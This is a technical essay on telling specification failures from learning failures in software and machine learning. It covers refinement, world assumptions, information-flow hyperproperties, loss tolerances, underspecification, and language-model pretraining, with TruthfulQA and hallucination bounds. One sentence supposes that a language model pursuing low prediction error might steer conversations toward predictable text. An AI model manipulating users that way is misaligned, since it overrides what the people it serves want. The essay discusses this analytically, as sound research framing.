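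Both orders meet the specification. If the designers wanted customers to leave with their cards, then R ⋢ S, and the forgotten cards are a specification failure. But the specification contains nothing false, and the harmful order came from a developer who had to choose one of the two. Inductive bias plays a similar role in machine learning. Jacquot and Mashkoor conclude that developers should validate at every stage, since each refinement can introduce a choice that nobody has checked against the designers' intent.

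### One program, three specifications

The transitivity result assumes that we know what S is, and a small example shows what can happen when we don't. The designers want a program that returns |x|, the size of x without its sign, for the integers from −2 to 2. They train it on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and the resulting program returns x. It is right on the training inputs and wrong on −2 and −1.

Three specifications fit the training data equally well:

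S₁ = [0 ≤ x ≤ 2, y = |x|]

S₂ = [−2 ≤ x ≤ 2, y = |x|]

S₃ = [−2 ≤ x ≤ 2, y = x]

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | R ⊑ S? | S ⊑ P? | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| Program P | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| S₁ | anything | anything | 0 | 1 | 2 | no | yes | specification |
| S₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes | no | learning |
| S₃ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no | yes | specification |

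S₁ is a partial specification that guarantees nothing for negative inputs. The intent guarantees the result 1 when x is −1, but S₁ does not, so R ⋢ S₁. The program meets S₁ because it is right wherever S₁ applies. S₂ is the same as the intent, and the program fails to meet it. S₃ is wrong about the negative numbers, and the program follows it exactly.

The program, the intent and the training data are the same in all three cases, so we can't determine which kind of failure occurred by testing the program. We need evidence about the specification itself, such as CoinRun's reward code, which shows that CoinRun is like S₂. Wentworth in effect treated CoinRun as S₁ when he counted the training situations as part of the objective. In the pull-request quiz, the programmer's judgment is like S₂ and the click on the merge button is like S₃.

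S₂ and S₃ are both extensions of S₁, meaning that they keep its requirements and add requirements for the inputs it doesn't cover. If the output must be a whole number from −2 to 2, an extension can assign any of five outputs to each of the inputs −2 and −1, which makes 25 extensions. Only S₂ captures the intent, and only S₃ agrees with the program. Under each of the other 23, such as the one that requires 0 for every negative input, both the specification and the learning fail.

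The labels are also an unreliable guide to the repair. Under S₁, the failure belongs to the specification, so the designers should extend the specification to negative numbers, perhaps by adding an example that pairs −1 with 1. Under S₂, the failure belongs to the learning, so they should vary the training, perhaps by adding the same example. But an example generated from S₃ would pair −1 with −1 and reinforce the mistake. To fix the program, the designers mainly need a source of new examples that is right about negative numbers.

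### False assumptions about the world

A specification that covers every input can still fail for a reason that neither half of the split describes well. People usually want something to happen in the world, but a program controls only the signals it sends. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave describe this gap by defining a requirement as a desired relationship among things in a system's environment. A specification describes machine behaviour sufficient to bring that relationship about, and it mentions only things at the boundary that the machine shares with its environment.

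Getting from one to the other requires assumptions about how the environment behaves. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave recounts how this work led to a short reference model by Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*. Its central condition is

W, S ⊢ R

where W is the set of assumptions about the world. The formula means that R follows logically from W and S together. For a car that should stay in its lane, R is about the position of the car on the road and S is about camera images and steering commands. W includes the assumption that the steering works.

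Lufthansa Flight 2904, which ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993, shows how W can fail. CMU's *Gathering Requirements*, a set of 2023 lecture slides by Eunsuk Kang and Christian Kästner, gives a simplified account. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing but is dangerous in the air, so it had to be available if and only if the plane was on the ground. The software could not check this directly, so it allowed reverse thrust if sensors detected 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear, or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The designers assumed that a plane's wheels turn when it is on the ground. But the runway was wet, and the wheels did not turn as expected. When the pilot tried to use reverse thrust, the software prevented it.

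In this account, the software met its specification, and the specification would have been adequate if the assumption had been true. Under the model, the designers get R if W is true, W and S together imply R, and P meets S. When they don't get R, there are therefore three possible sources of failure: an assumption was false, the specification was inadequate even given the assumptions, or the program did not meet the specification.

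The designers' mistake was about how wheels behave on wet runways, so rereading the rule would not have revealed it. The repair need not change the rule either, since an airport could make the assumption true by improving runway drainage. Because the rule did not achieve its intent in the actual weather, we could still call the accident a specification failure. That would keep the two-way split but hide what the designers had to learn.

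Distribution shift often takes this form, because the designers had assumed it would not happen. CMU's slides give the example of predictive policing, where a system's output changes the environment it makes predictions about.

Program errors may cause only a small share of failures in ordinary software. The same slides cite a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council, which attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code. Most of the failures came from poorly understood requirements or usability problems. The 3% figure is weak evidence about machine learning, where the step from S to P is much less reliable than ordinary programming.

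### Intents that compare several runs

Refinement can also fail to protect the intent when every assumption about the world is true. Suppose that a program has access to a secret bit h, which is 0 or 1, and the designers want its output to reveal nothing about h. They write a specification that allows the output to be 0 or 1, whatever h is. Writing each run as a pair (h, output), the specification allows four runs:

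(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)

A program that prints h has two possible runs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The specification allows both, so S ⊑ P, but anyone who sees the output knows the secret.

A run in which the secret h is 1 and the output is 1 could also have come from a program that ignores h. The leak appears only when we compare runs and see that the output always matches h. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs a "hyperproperty", in contrast to a trace property, which each run must satisfy separately. Refinement preserves every trace property, because removing runs from a system cannot introduce a bad one. But removing runs can change how the remaining ones compare, so refinement can break a hyperproperty.

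The transitivity result still holds, although this example looks like a counterexample. The specification has the property that the designers want, since both outputs are possible for either value of the secret, and the program refines the specification but lacks the property. However, the proof concerned a chain of refinements, and "the specification has the property" is not the same as R ⊑ S. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) similarly distinguishes the properties that a specification describes, which refinement preserves, from the properties of the specification itself, which it does not. Calling the result a paradox may therefore be an overstatement.

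Which side of the split the leak falls on depends on what it means for S to capture R. If it is enough that S itself has the desired property, then the specification is sound, the program meets it, and the failure falls on neither side. If every program that meets S must have the property, then the specification was at fault for allowing the leaky program. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) favours the second reading, under which a specification that permits a leak is already insecure. This reading restores the rule that every failure falls on at least one side, but it requires designers to consider every program that their specification allows, as well as whether the specification itself looks right.

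Some intents that compare runs cause no such trouble. Suppose a bank wants any two applicants with the same finances to get the same decision. If no pair in a set of runs breaks this rule, removing runs cannot create one that does. Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement works for exactly those hyperproperties that still hold whenever runs are removed. Removing runs can break a limit on an average. Their example is a service whose mean response time over all runs must be at most one second. A specification that allows responses of 0.2 and 1.6 seconds meets this target, since their mean is 0.9 seconds. A program that always takes 1.6 seconds refines the specification but misses the target. Scored objectives raise the same issue because they usually average over many runs.

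The problem occurs in real systems. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines it in ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems that keeps programs in separate partitions. Suppose that partition A may send messages to partition B, but B must not send anything to A. Under the standard, A learns whether B's message queue is full. B can control this by reading its messages or leaving them in the queue, so it can signal to A without sending a message. An ordinary refinement proof can miss this leak if it compares only the messages in the queues and not what the sender learns. Sun and colleagues removed the leak by letting the system silently discard messages when a queue is full, and proved that the revised design was secure.

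One general remedy, used by Sun and colleagues, is to require that observers be unable to tell apart the possible outcomes of any step. They adopted this rule from the security proofs of two operating-system kernels, seL4 and CertiKOS. The rule excludes the leaky program, but also a harmless one that prints 0 or 1 at random. Sun and colleagues argue that this is a minor limitation, since several real systems have been verified under the same rule. Another remedy is to require a fair coin toss instead of permitting either output. In pGCL, a programming language that treats chance and permitted choice separately, a program that prints the secret does not refine a program that tosses a coin.

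## What is the specification when a program is learned from data?

A neural network's training program receives a loss formula and a collection of examples, rather than a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. It is not obvious which of these two inputs, if either, is the written objective. The choice matters because the same mistake can be a specification failure under one specification and a learning failure under another, as the |x| example showed.

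Suppose a carmaker trains a network to label objects in camera images as pedestrians or vehicles. The training images include no rainy nights, and on a rainy night the network labels a pedestrian as a vehicle.

### Candidates for the written objective

A common loss formula is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss can't be computed for the new image until someone supplies that label, whereas CoinRun's reward code computes the reward from the game's state. The formula also contains nothing about pedestrians, so if someone swapped all the labels in the data, the same formula would train a network to give the opposite answers equally well.

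The training set gives correct labels only for its own images, so it is a partial specification. A network that memorised those labels and guessed on all other images would meet it.

A third candidate combines the loss formula with a probability distribution D of images x and their correct labels y. The objective is then the average loss of the network f:

L(f) = E_(x,y)~D [ℓ(f(x), y)]

where ℓ is the loss on a single image. Memorising the training set is no longer enough. But nobody has written D down, and the designers have to decide whether it describes the roads where they collected images or the roads where the cars will drive.

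Designers usually also keep a test set, a collection of examples that they leave out of training and use to check the result. The test set is therefore a standard for accepting a network more than an objective for building one. This distinction can weaken when developers keep revising a model after looking at its test results because, as Kästner (2025) warns in *Machine Learning in Production*, they gradually fit the model to the test set.

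Kästner also suggests we could regard the trained model itself as the specification, which the training program derived from data. The implementation is then the software that runs the model.

| Written objective | What it requires for the pedestrian | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss formula alone | nothing until someone labels the image | undecided |
| Training set | nothing | specification |
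| Average loss on the roads where the images came from | little or nothing | specification |
| Average loss on the roads where the cars drive | a high probability for "pedestrian" | learning, if the average loss is too high |
| Test set | nothing, unless it includes rainy nights | specification, or possibly learning if it does |
| Trained model | the label "vehicle" | specification |

The average loss on the roads where the cars drive is the best candidate for a clean split, because it is separate from the network and applies to the new image. But nobody can compute it exactly, and a test set can estimate it only if the test images resemble those the cars will encounter.

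### Is a wrong label a bug?

Kästner argues that engineers use machine learning because they have no specification. A function that returns the date after a given date has exact rules, so one wrong date is a bug. Nobody can write such rules for detecting cancer in a scan. Developers have a general description of the task and some examples, which he accepts as partial or implicit specifications, and they expect the model to make some mistakes. He therefore advises against the term "model bug". He considers model evaluation to be validation rather than verification, because its purpose is to determine whether the model is good enough for its users. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) keep the word "bug" but also tolerate wrong predictions as long as their proportion stays within a statistical limit.

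Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, agree that machine learning models lack a requirements specification, but they want engineers to write one for safety-critical systems such as automated cars. They treat test data as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification. The usual practice is to divide one collection of data into a training set and a test set. They propose that engineers first describe the conditions of use and the performance that each condition demands, then collect test data to match. Their example looks like this:

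| Conditions | Share of test data | Required accuracy on pedestrians | Required accuracy on vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

If pedestrians appear in the same proportions as in the test data, these targets average 88%. But a single target of 88% would be much weaker, because a network could reach it by recognising 95% of pedestrians in the first three conditions and only 25% on rainy nights.

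This scheme also helps with the disagreement about whether CoinRun's training levels were part of its specification. The levels, like the other training data, would be part of the design specification, and the fault would lie there rather than in the requirement to get the coin. But Kuwajima and colleagues do not think test data can cover everything. Engineers need other methods to check, for example, that tiny changes to an image do not change its label.

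The two views are closer than they seem. Even the strictest target in the table allows the network to miss one pedestrian in ten, so a single wrong label doesn't violate it, but too high a rate of wrong labels does. Designers can therefore specify the network's performance over many images without specifying it for each image. This lets them establish that training failed, but not that a particular accident was a learning failure.

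Kästner's argument is also compatible with people judging single images. Nobody can write down a rule that separates pedestrians from vehicles, but people can usually label a new image correctly. His argument is stronger for his example of transcribing speech, where it is less obvious when a transcript is good enough. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) argues that engineers still need a systematic process for modelling the requirements of machine learning systems.

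### How a score becomes a specification

A loss function ranks networks from better to worse, but it does not separate acceptable networks from unacceptable ones. To get a specification, designers have to add a tolerance ε:

P meets S if L(P) ≤ L* + ε

where L* is the lowest possible average loss.

The unit of the loss −ln p is the nat. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 1 loses 0 nats, and one that gives it a probability of 0.135 loses 2 nats. Suppose that pedestrians on rainy nights appear in one image out of 1,000. The best possible network loses nothing on these images. The carmaker's network loses 2 nats on each of them and matches the best network everywhere else. Its excess loss is

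0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats

The same network, making the same mistakes, meets its specification if ε = 0.01 but not if ε = 0.001. With ε = 0.01, this is a specification failure, because the designers wanted the network to recognise these pedestrians and the specification was too loose to require it. With ε = 0.001, it is a learning failure. If the designers choose ε only after an accident, they can therefore choose which kind of failure it was.

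Even a tolerance of 0.01 permits a loss of 10 nats on each rainy-night image. The network could give "pedestrian" a probability of about 1 in 22,000 on those images and still pass. The theorem about cheese and corners in mazes also relied on the fact that the average loss can be small even when the loss in rare cases is large.

Lowering ε for everything may require more data or computing power than the designers have. They could instead multiply the loss on rainy-night pedestrians by 100, which would raise the excess to 0.2 nats and make the network fail under either tolerance. Or they could set a separate tolerance for each condition, as in the table of driving conditions. Either way, they must know in advance which rare cases matter. Sometimes they do, as in Kästner's example of cancer screening, where about 1 patient in 2,000 has cancer. A model that always predicts "no cancer" is right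 for more than 99.9% of patients but misses every case the screening exists to find.

### When training uses a substitute loss

Designers often judge a network by one formula and train it with another. They might judge the pedestrian network by its error rate, the share of images it labels wrongly. But training makes small adjustments, and most change no labels, so the error rate seldom shows which adjustment would help. The designers therefore train with a smoother formula, called a surrogate loss. This makes a specification failure possible even if the error rate is exactly what they care about.

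Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, show when the substitution is safe for tasks with two labels, +1 and −1. The system outputs a number f, and the sign of f is its label. One surrogate is the exponential loss, exp(−yf), where y is the correct label. Suppose an image is so blurred that 70% of images like it show a pedestrian (+1) and 30% show a vehicle (−1). The average loss on such images is

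0.7 exp(−f) + 0.3 exp(f)

This is lowest at f = ½ ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42, where it is about 0.92. If f is zero or negative, the loss is at least 1. The system that minimises the surrogate therefore answers "pedestrian", which also gives the lowest error rate. Bartlett and colleagues call a surrogate classification-calibrated if it favours the more common label in this way for every proportion except 50%. They prove that

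ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate loss

where each excess is the distance from the best possible value, and ψ is a function that depends only on the choice of surrogate. If the surrogate is calibrated, reducing the excess on the right to zero also reduces the excess error rate to zero. The surrogate then captures the intent, provided that the intent is a low error rate.

A tolerance on the surrogate does not carry over unchanged. For the exponential loss,

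ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²)

so an excess surrogate loss of 0.002 can allow an excess error rate of 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. To guarantee an excess of no more than one percentage point, the designers would need a tolerance of about 0.00005. These are worst cases, but Bartlett and colleagues prove that no better guarantee of this form holds for all distributions of data.

The theorem concerns averages over the whole distribution rather than a sample, and "best possible" means the best among essentially all functions. Real training searches only a limited family of functions, and Zhong (2025) points out in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that the classical guarantee is not relevant in that case.

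A very small family shows the problem. Suppose that the system can only compute f = wx, where training chooses the number w. In 60% of cases x is 1 and the label is +1, and in the other 40% x is 10 and the label is −1. A positive w gives the right label in 60% of cases, and a negative w in 40%. But the average exponential loss is

0.6 exp(−w) + 0.4 exp(10w)

which is lowest at w ≈ −0.17. Perfect training on this loss therefore picks the worse sign. With a more flexible family, the same loss would lead to a system that labels every case correctly.

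The written objective is still separate from the system that training produces, but designers can't judge whether a surrogate loss captures their intent without knowing which systems training can produce. Zhong derives bounds that take this range of systems into account, and also proves that for some tasks and losses no useful bound exists. One such task is to label inputs correctly even after an adversary has slightly altered them.

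### Three sources of excess loss

Once designers have chosen an average loss L, learning theory can divide a system's excess loss into parts. Bottou and Bousquet compare four functions in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. The losses in this table are made up for illustration.

| Function | Description | Average loss L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f* | the best function of any kind | 0.30 |
| f_F | the best function in the family F that the system can represent | 0.32 |
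| f_n | the function in F with the lowest loss on the n training examples | 0.37 |
| f̃_n | the function that training returns | 0.38 |

The excess loss is then

L(f̃_n) − L(f*) = [L(f_F) − L(f*)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_F)] + [L(f̃_n) − L(f_n)]

0.08 = 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01

Bottou and Bousquet average each part over possible training sets. The first part, the approximation error, arises because the family is too limited. The second, the estimation error, arises because the training examples are only a sample. The third, the optimisation error, arises because training stops before it reaches the lowest loss on those examples. A larger family reduces the approximation error but tends to increase the estimation error.

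If the written objective is L, all three parts belong to the learning side. If it is the loss on the training examples, only the optimisation error does, because f_n meets that objective perfectly. The estimation error then becomes a specification problem, because the training examples did not represent D well enough. In restating the argument about full optimisation, Wentworth also separated generalisation error from incomplete optimisation, but included no term for a family that is too small.

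The equation holds exactly whenever all four functions have definite losses, since it only adds and subtracts the same quantities. Interpreting the parts requires further assumptions. Bottou and Bousquet assume that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution D that defines L. If the cars drive on different roads, none of the three parts includes the resulting loss. They also assume that f*, f_F and f_n are unique. If many functions fit the training examples equally well, f_n could be any of them, and the boundary between estimation error and optimisation error depends on which we choose.

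Stopping short of f_n can even be sensible, so a shortfall on the training objective is not always a fault that designers should repair. Bottou and Bousquet compare four training algorithms given the same limited computing time. The two that adjust the system after each random example are the worst at minimising the training loss, but they achieve the lowest loss on new data because they process more examples. The analysis covers simpler systems than neural networks.

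### Equal scores, different behaviour

The assumption of a single best function is badly wrong for modern neural networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on another collection of images.

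They then tested the copies on ImageNet photographs, on distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the copies' average accuracy as a percentage, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
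| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on distorted ones. Even on ordinary images, where the copies had nearly the same accuracy, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the images on average.

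However, the random seed accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Every copy of ResNet-50 did far worse on pixelated images, with accuracy falling by an average of 56 percentage points. Most of that drop must come from something all the copies shared, such as their design or training data. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed produces only some of the systems that would score equally well.

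They also give a case in which neither a wrong model nor poor optimisation can be to blame. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people I grows according to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

The early data determine only the difference β − 1/D. With time in days, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 1.2 and D = 1. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and only about 1.5% with the second. Which forecast training returns depends on the starting value of D. Separate data on how long patients stay infectious would show which pair is right.

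D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure. In one example of the latter, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier learned to rely on the marks. The marks carried information from the doctors' examinations that the rest of the image might not contain, so the classifier that scores best on such data has to use them. In an underspecified process, however, some of the best-scoring systems may behave well in use while others behave badly.

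If the written objective covers only the training distribution, both problems count as specification failures under refinement, because the objective permits a bad system in each case. To fix the ink-mark problem, the designers must change the data or the objective, and the classifier they want will score worse on the old data. But they can add requirements to an underspecified process without lowering the original score.

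D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour that a system will need in use. Researchers may have been slow to adopt this. Ghamizi and colleagues examined 30 papers on testing deep learning published in leading software engineering venues between 2018 and 2022. None measured whether its new test inputs could improve a model's performance on a different distribution.

### More correct without being correct

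Formal methods can compare imperfect programs without a score, using what Ali Mili and his co-authors call relative correctness. For programs that always give the same result on the same input, P′ is more correct than P if it gives an acceptable result on every input where P does, and on at least one other input.

Three programs are meant to return |x| for the integers from −2 to 2. The third returns |x| except at −2, where it returns 0.

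| Program | Inputs with the right result | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns x | 0, 1, 2 | 3 out of 5 |
| Returns −x | −2, −1, 0 | 3 out of 5 |
| Returns 0 at −2, otherwise \|x\| | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 4 out of 5 |

The program that scores 4 is more correct than the one that returns x. It is not more correct than the one that returns −x, despite its higher score, because it gets −2 wrong, so someone who relied on the result for −2 would be worse off after the change. Relative correctness is weaker than refinement because P′ refines P only if it is at least as correct as P with respect to every specification, not just the one the designers have in mind.

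Mili and his co-authors use this idea to define a fault as a part of a program whose replacement could make the program more correct. A program can therefore have a definite fault even if it would still make mistakes after the repair. This definition partly answers Kästner's objection to the word "bug", but it is hard to apply to neural networks. Retraining can change the labels a network gives to many images at once, correcting some and making others wrong. If two networks have equal accuracy on a test set, neither is more correct than the other on those images, even if they label many of them differently.

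### Malfunction and insufficiency in road vehicles

Carmakers use separate international standards for two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that loses power. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but whose specification or performance is insufficient, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun.

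This division resembles the split between learning failure and specification failure, but the two differ for learned systems. On the rainy night, the carmaker's network carried out the calculations that training had produced, so nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The mistake falls under ISO 21448 whether the designers forgot to require good performance on rainy nights or required it and the network learned it badly. An error in the software that runs the network would fall under ISO 26262. For this network, then, the boundary between the standards lies between the trained model and the software that runs it. Kästner puts the boundary between specification and implementation in the same place when he treats the model as the specification.

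## Can pretraining on text fail in both ways?

The language models behind chatbots begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text from the internet, books and other sources. Developers usually then train this base model further to follow instructions. Pretraining uses neither a reward function nor labels written for the purpose, because the correct prediction is whatever comes next in the text. The objective is therefore easy to compute on existing text, but it is less clear what it requires when the model has to continue something new that a user has typed.

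### Predicting the next token

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. As with the pedestrian network, the loss on each token is −ln p, where p is now the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy is the average of this loss over a distribution of text.

Suppose 70% of the passages in the training text that begin "If you smash a mirror" continue with seven years of bad luck, and 30% continue with broken glass. We can compare three models, treating each continuation as a single token.

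| Model | Probability of "bad luck" | Probability of "broken glass" | Average loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the text | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Gives equal probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Nearly always literal | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |

The first loss is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61, and no model can do better, because the text itself is unpredictable. In general, if p is the distribution of the text and q is the model's distribution,

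cross-entropy = entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model is from the text. It is zero for the model that matches the text and 2.62 for the literal model, so training pushes a model away from the literal answer.

If the written objective is the average loss over p, the specification is at fault when text from p that starts with the prompt would not contain what the designers want. The learning is at fault when the model's output does not match what p would produce.

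### What was GPT-3's objective?

Both questions assume that we know what p is. Alignment researchers have considered four candidates for the "base objective" that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on.

| Candidate objective | What it requires on a prompt outside the training data |
| --- | --- |
| Predict the next word | the word that really comes next, if there is one |
| Predict the next word, assuming typical internet text from 2019 | the words that usually follow such a prompt in that kind of text |
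| Predict the next word, assuming a weighted random sample from the dataset | nothing |
| Predict the next word, assuming a sample from the text that training actually used | nothing |

The two answers that mention the dataset most closely describe what OpenAI did. But they make a learning failure on a new prompt impossible by definition, because the objective they describe doesn't score GPT-3's output on prompts outside the dataset. Some researchers accept this, holding that there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on text it never processed, only about the signal it would have received.

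The broader answers have gaps too. When GPT-3 replies to a user, no next word exists until GPT-3 produces one, so there is nothing to check its prediction against. Replies to many new prompts can be judged against "typical internet text", but nobody wrote down what counts as typical. One way to keep the split is to accept the ambiguity and call something a learning failure only when the model falls short on every reasonable reading of its objective.

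Evan Hubinger thinks this is the wrong question. He still finds "base objective" useful when designers want a system that optimises a specified objective, but few people want a language model to do that. A language model that actively pursued low prediction error might steer a conversation towards text that is easy to predict. People mostly hope that language models will generalise in some better way. Hubinger would rather ask designers for a "training story", in which they describe the kind of model they want and explain why their training should produce it. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* (2022) summarises the idea.

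Others worry that developers could use training stories to reassure themselves. Differences between a written objective and human values are easy to find, but it is harder to refute a developer who believes that the model does what it was meant to do. Training stories also don't remove the need to classify failures, because a story can go wrong through a bad training signal or unexpected generalisation.

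### When accurate prediction is the problem

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why language models give false answers. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812. The right answer is 152,643, and a model that had learned the patterns of multiplication in its training text would have given it. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The paper calls this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely in the training text. Judged by the average loss, the multiplication mistake is a learning failure and the mirror answer is a specification failure.

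A better predictor should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but produce more imitative falsehoods, which are false claims learned from human text. Lin and colleagues tested the second prediction with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful.

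Larger models might do worse for reasons other than imitation. Lin and colleagues had tested more than half of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, so the remaining ones might exploit some other weakness of large models. Small models also gave vaguer answers, which count as truthful if they assert nothing false. But larger models did worse even when they chose among given answers, and they did better than small models on similarly worded questions that didn't concern misconceptions. Both results support the imitation explanation, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) lists the trend as a case of "unwanted imitation".

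The prompt also matters because a perfect predictor would continue a physics textbook differently from a collection of superstitions. Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt significantly affected GPT-3's truthfulness. So an imitative falsehood is partly a fault in how people use a predictor. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that further training also reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

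### Why error-free text can still produce errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that removing falsehoods from the training text isn't enough to prevent a model from producing them. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training distribution p contains only valid texts. They then show that a base model's error rate is linked to how well it would work as an error detector.

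To use the model as a detector, we take a text that comes from p half the time and is a random error the other half. We accept the text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of texts that this detector misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"). The probability that the model generates an error satisfies

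err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and p give to the texts the detector accepts.

The inequality follows from the detector's two kinds of mistake. If the detector accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If the detector rejects a valid text, the model gives that text too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability must lie on other rejected texts, and most of it lies on errors if errors greatly outnumber valid texts.

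For example, suppose that a person's birthday never appears in the training data. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the detector rejects them all. It is right about every wrong date and wrong about the true one, which makes err_iiv = ½. Here δ = 0, and the inequality gives

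err ≥ 1 − 1/364 ≈ 0.9973

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.9973.

The model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but this raises the loss if the text would normally state a date. Spreading all the probability evenly over the dates gives an average loss of ln 365 ≈ 5.9 nats. Giving 90% to "I don't know" and spreading the rest evenly over the dates raises the loss to 8.2. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, so training should keep δ small.

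For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they derive a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and Vempala had proved a version without prompts or "I don't know" answers in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) explains that, under that theorem's assumptions, a calibrated model's error rate roughly equals the probability of the facts missing from its training data.

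These errors are hard to place on either side of the split. A perfect predictor of error-free text would make no errors, so judged by average loss, the model has a learning failure. But matching the text perfectly would take a prohibitive amount of data, and with less data the loss favours guessing. The designers could in principle prevent the errors with far more data, or with an objective that gives credit for "I don't know". Either repair would be enough, so whichever they made first would seem to account for the whole improvement. The warehouse robot is a milder case, in which each repair removed most of the damage.

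The specification is more clearly at fault in the tests that developers use to compare finished models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". A model that optimises such a score should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and would do better to abstain.

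### When training misses the right predictor

Some models fail because they are too simple. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its input is only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues prove that if "her" and "his" sentences are equally common, a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time.

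Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a less obvious learning failure. In their task, several separate paths lead out from one starting point, and the network must write down the path that ends at a given goal. Suppose that the paths are

5 → 33 → 8 → 61

5 → 12 → 40 → 27

The prompt lists the six links in random order, followed by the start, 5, and the goal, 61. The correct answer is 5, 33, 8, 61. The only difficult choice is the first step from 5, and working backwards from 61 to 8 and then to 33 makes it easy to find.

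During training, however, the network receives the correct earlier tokens at each position, a method called teacher forcing. When it has to predict 8, its input already includes 33, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 33. It can predict 61 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

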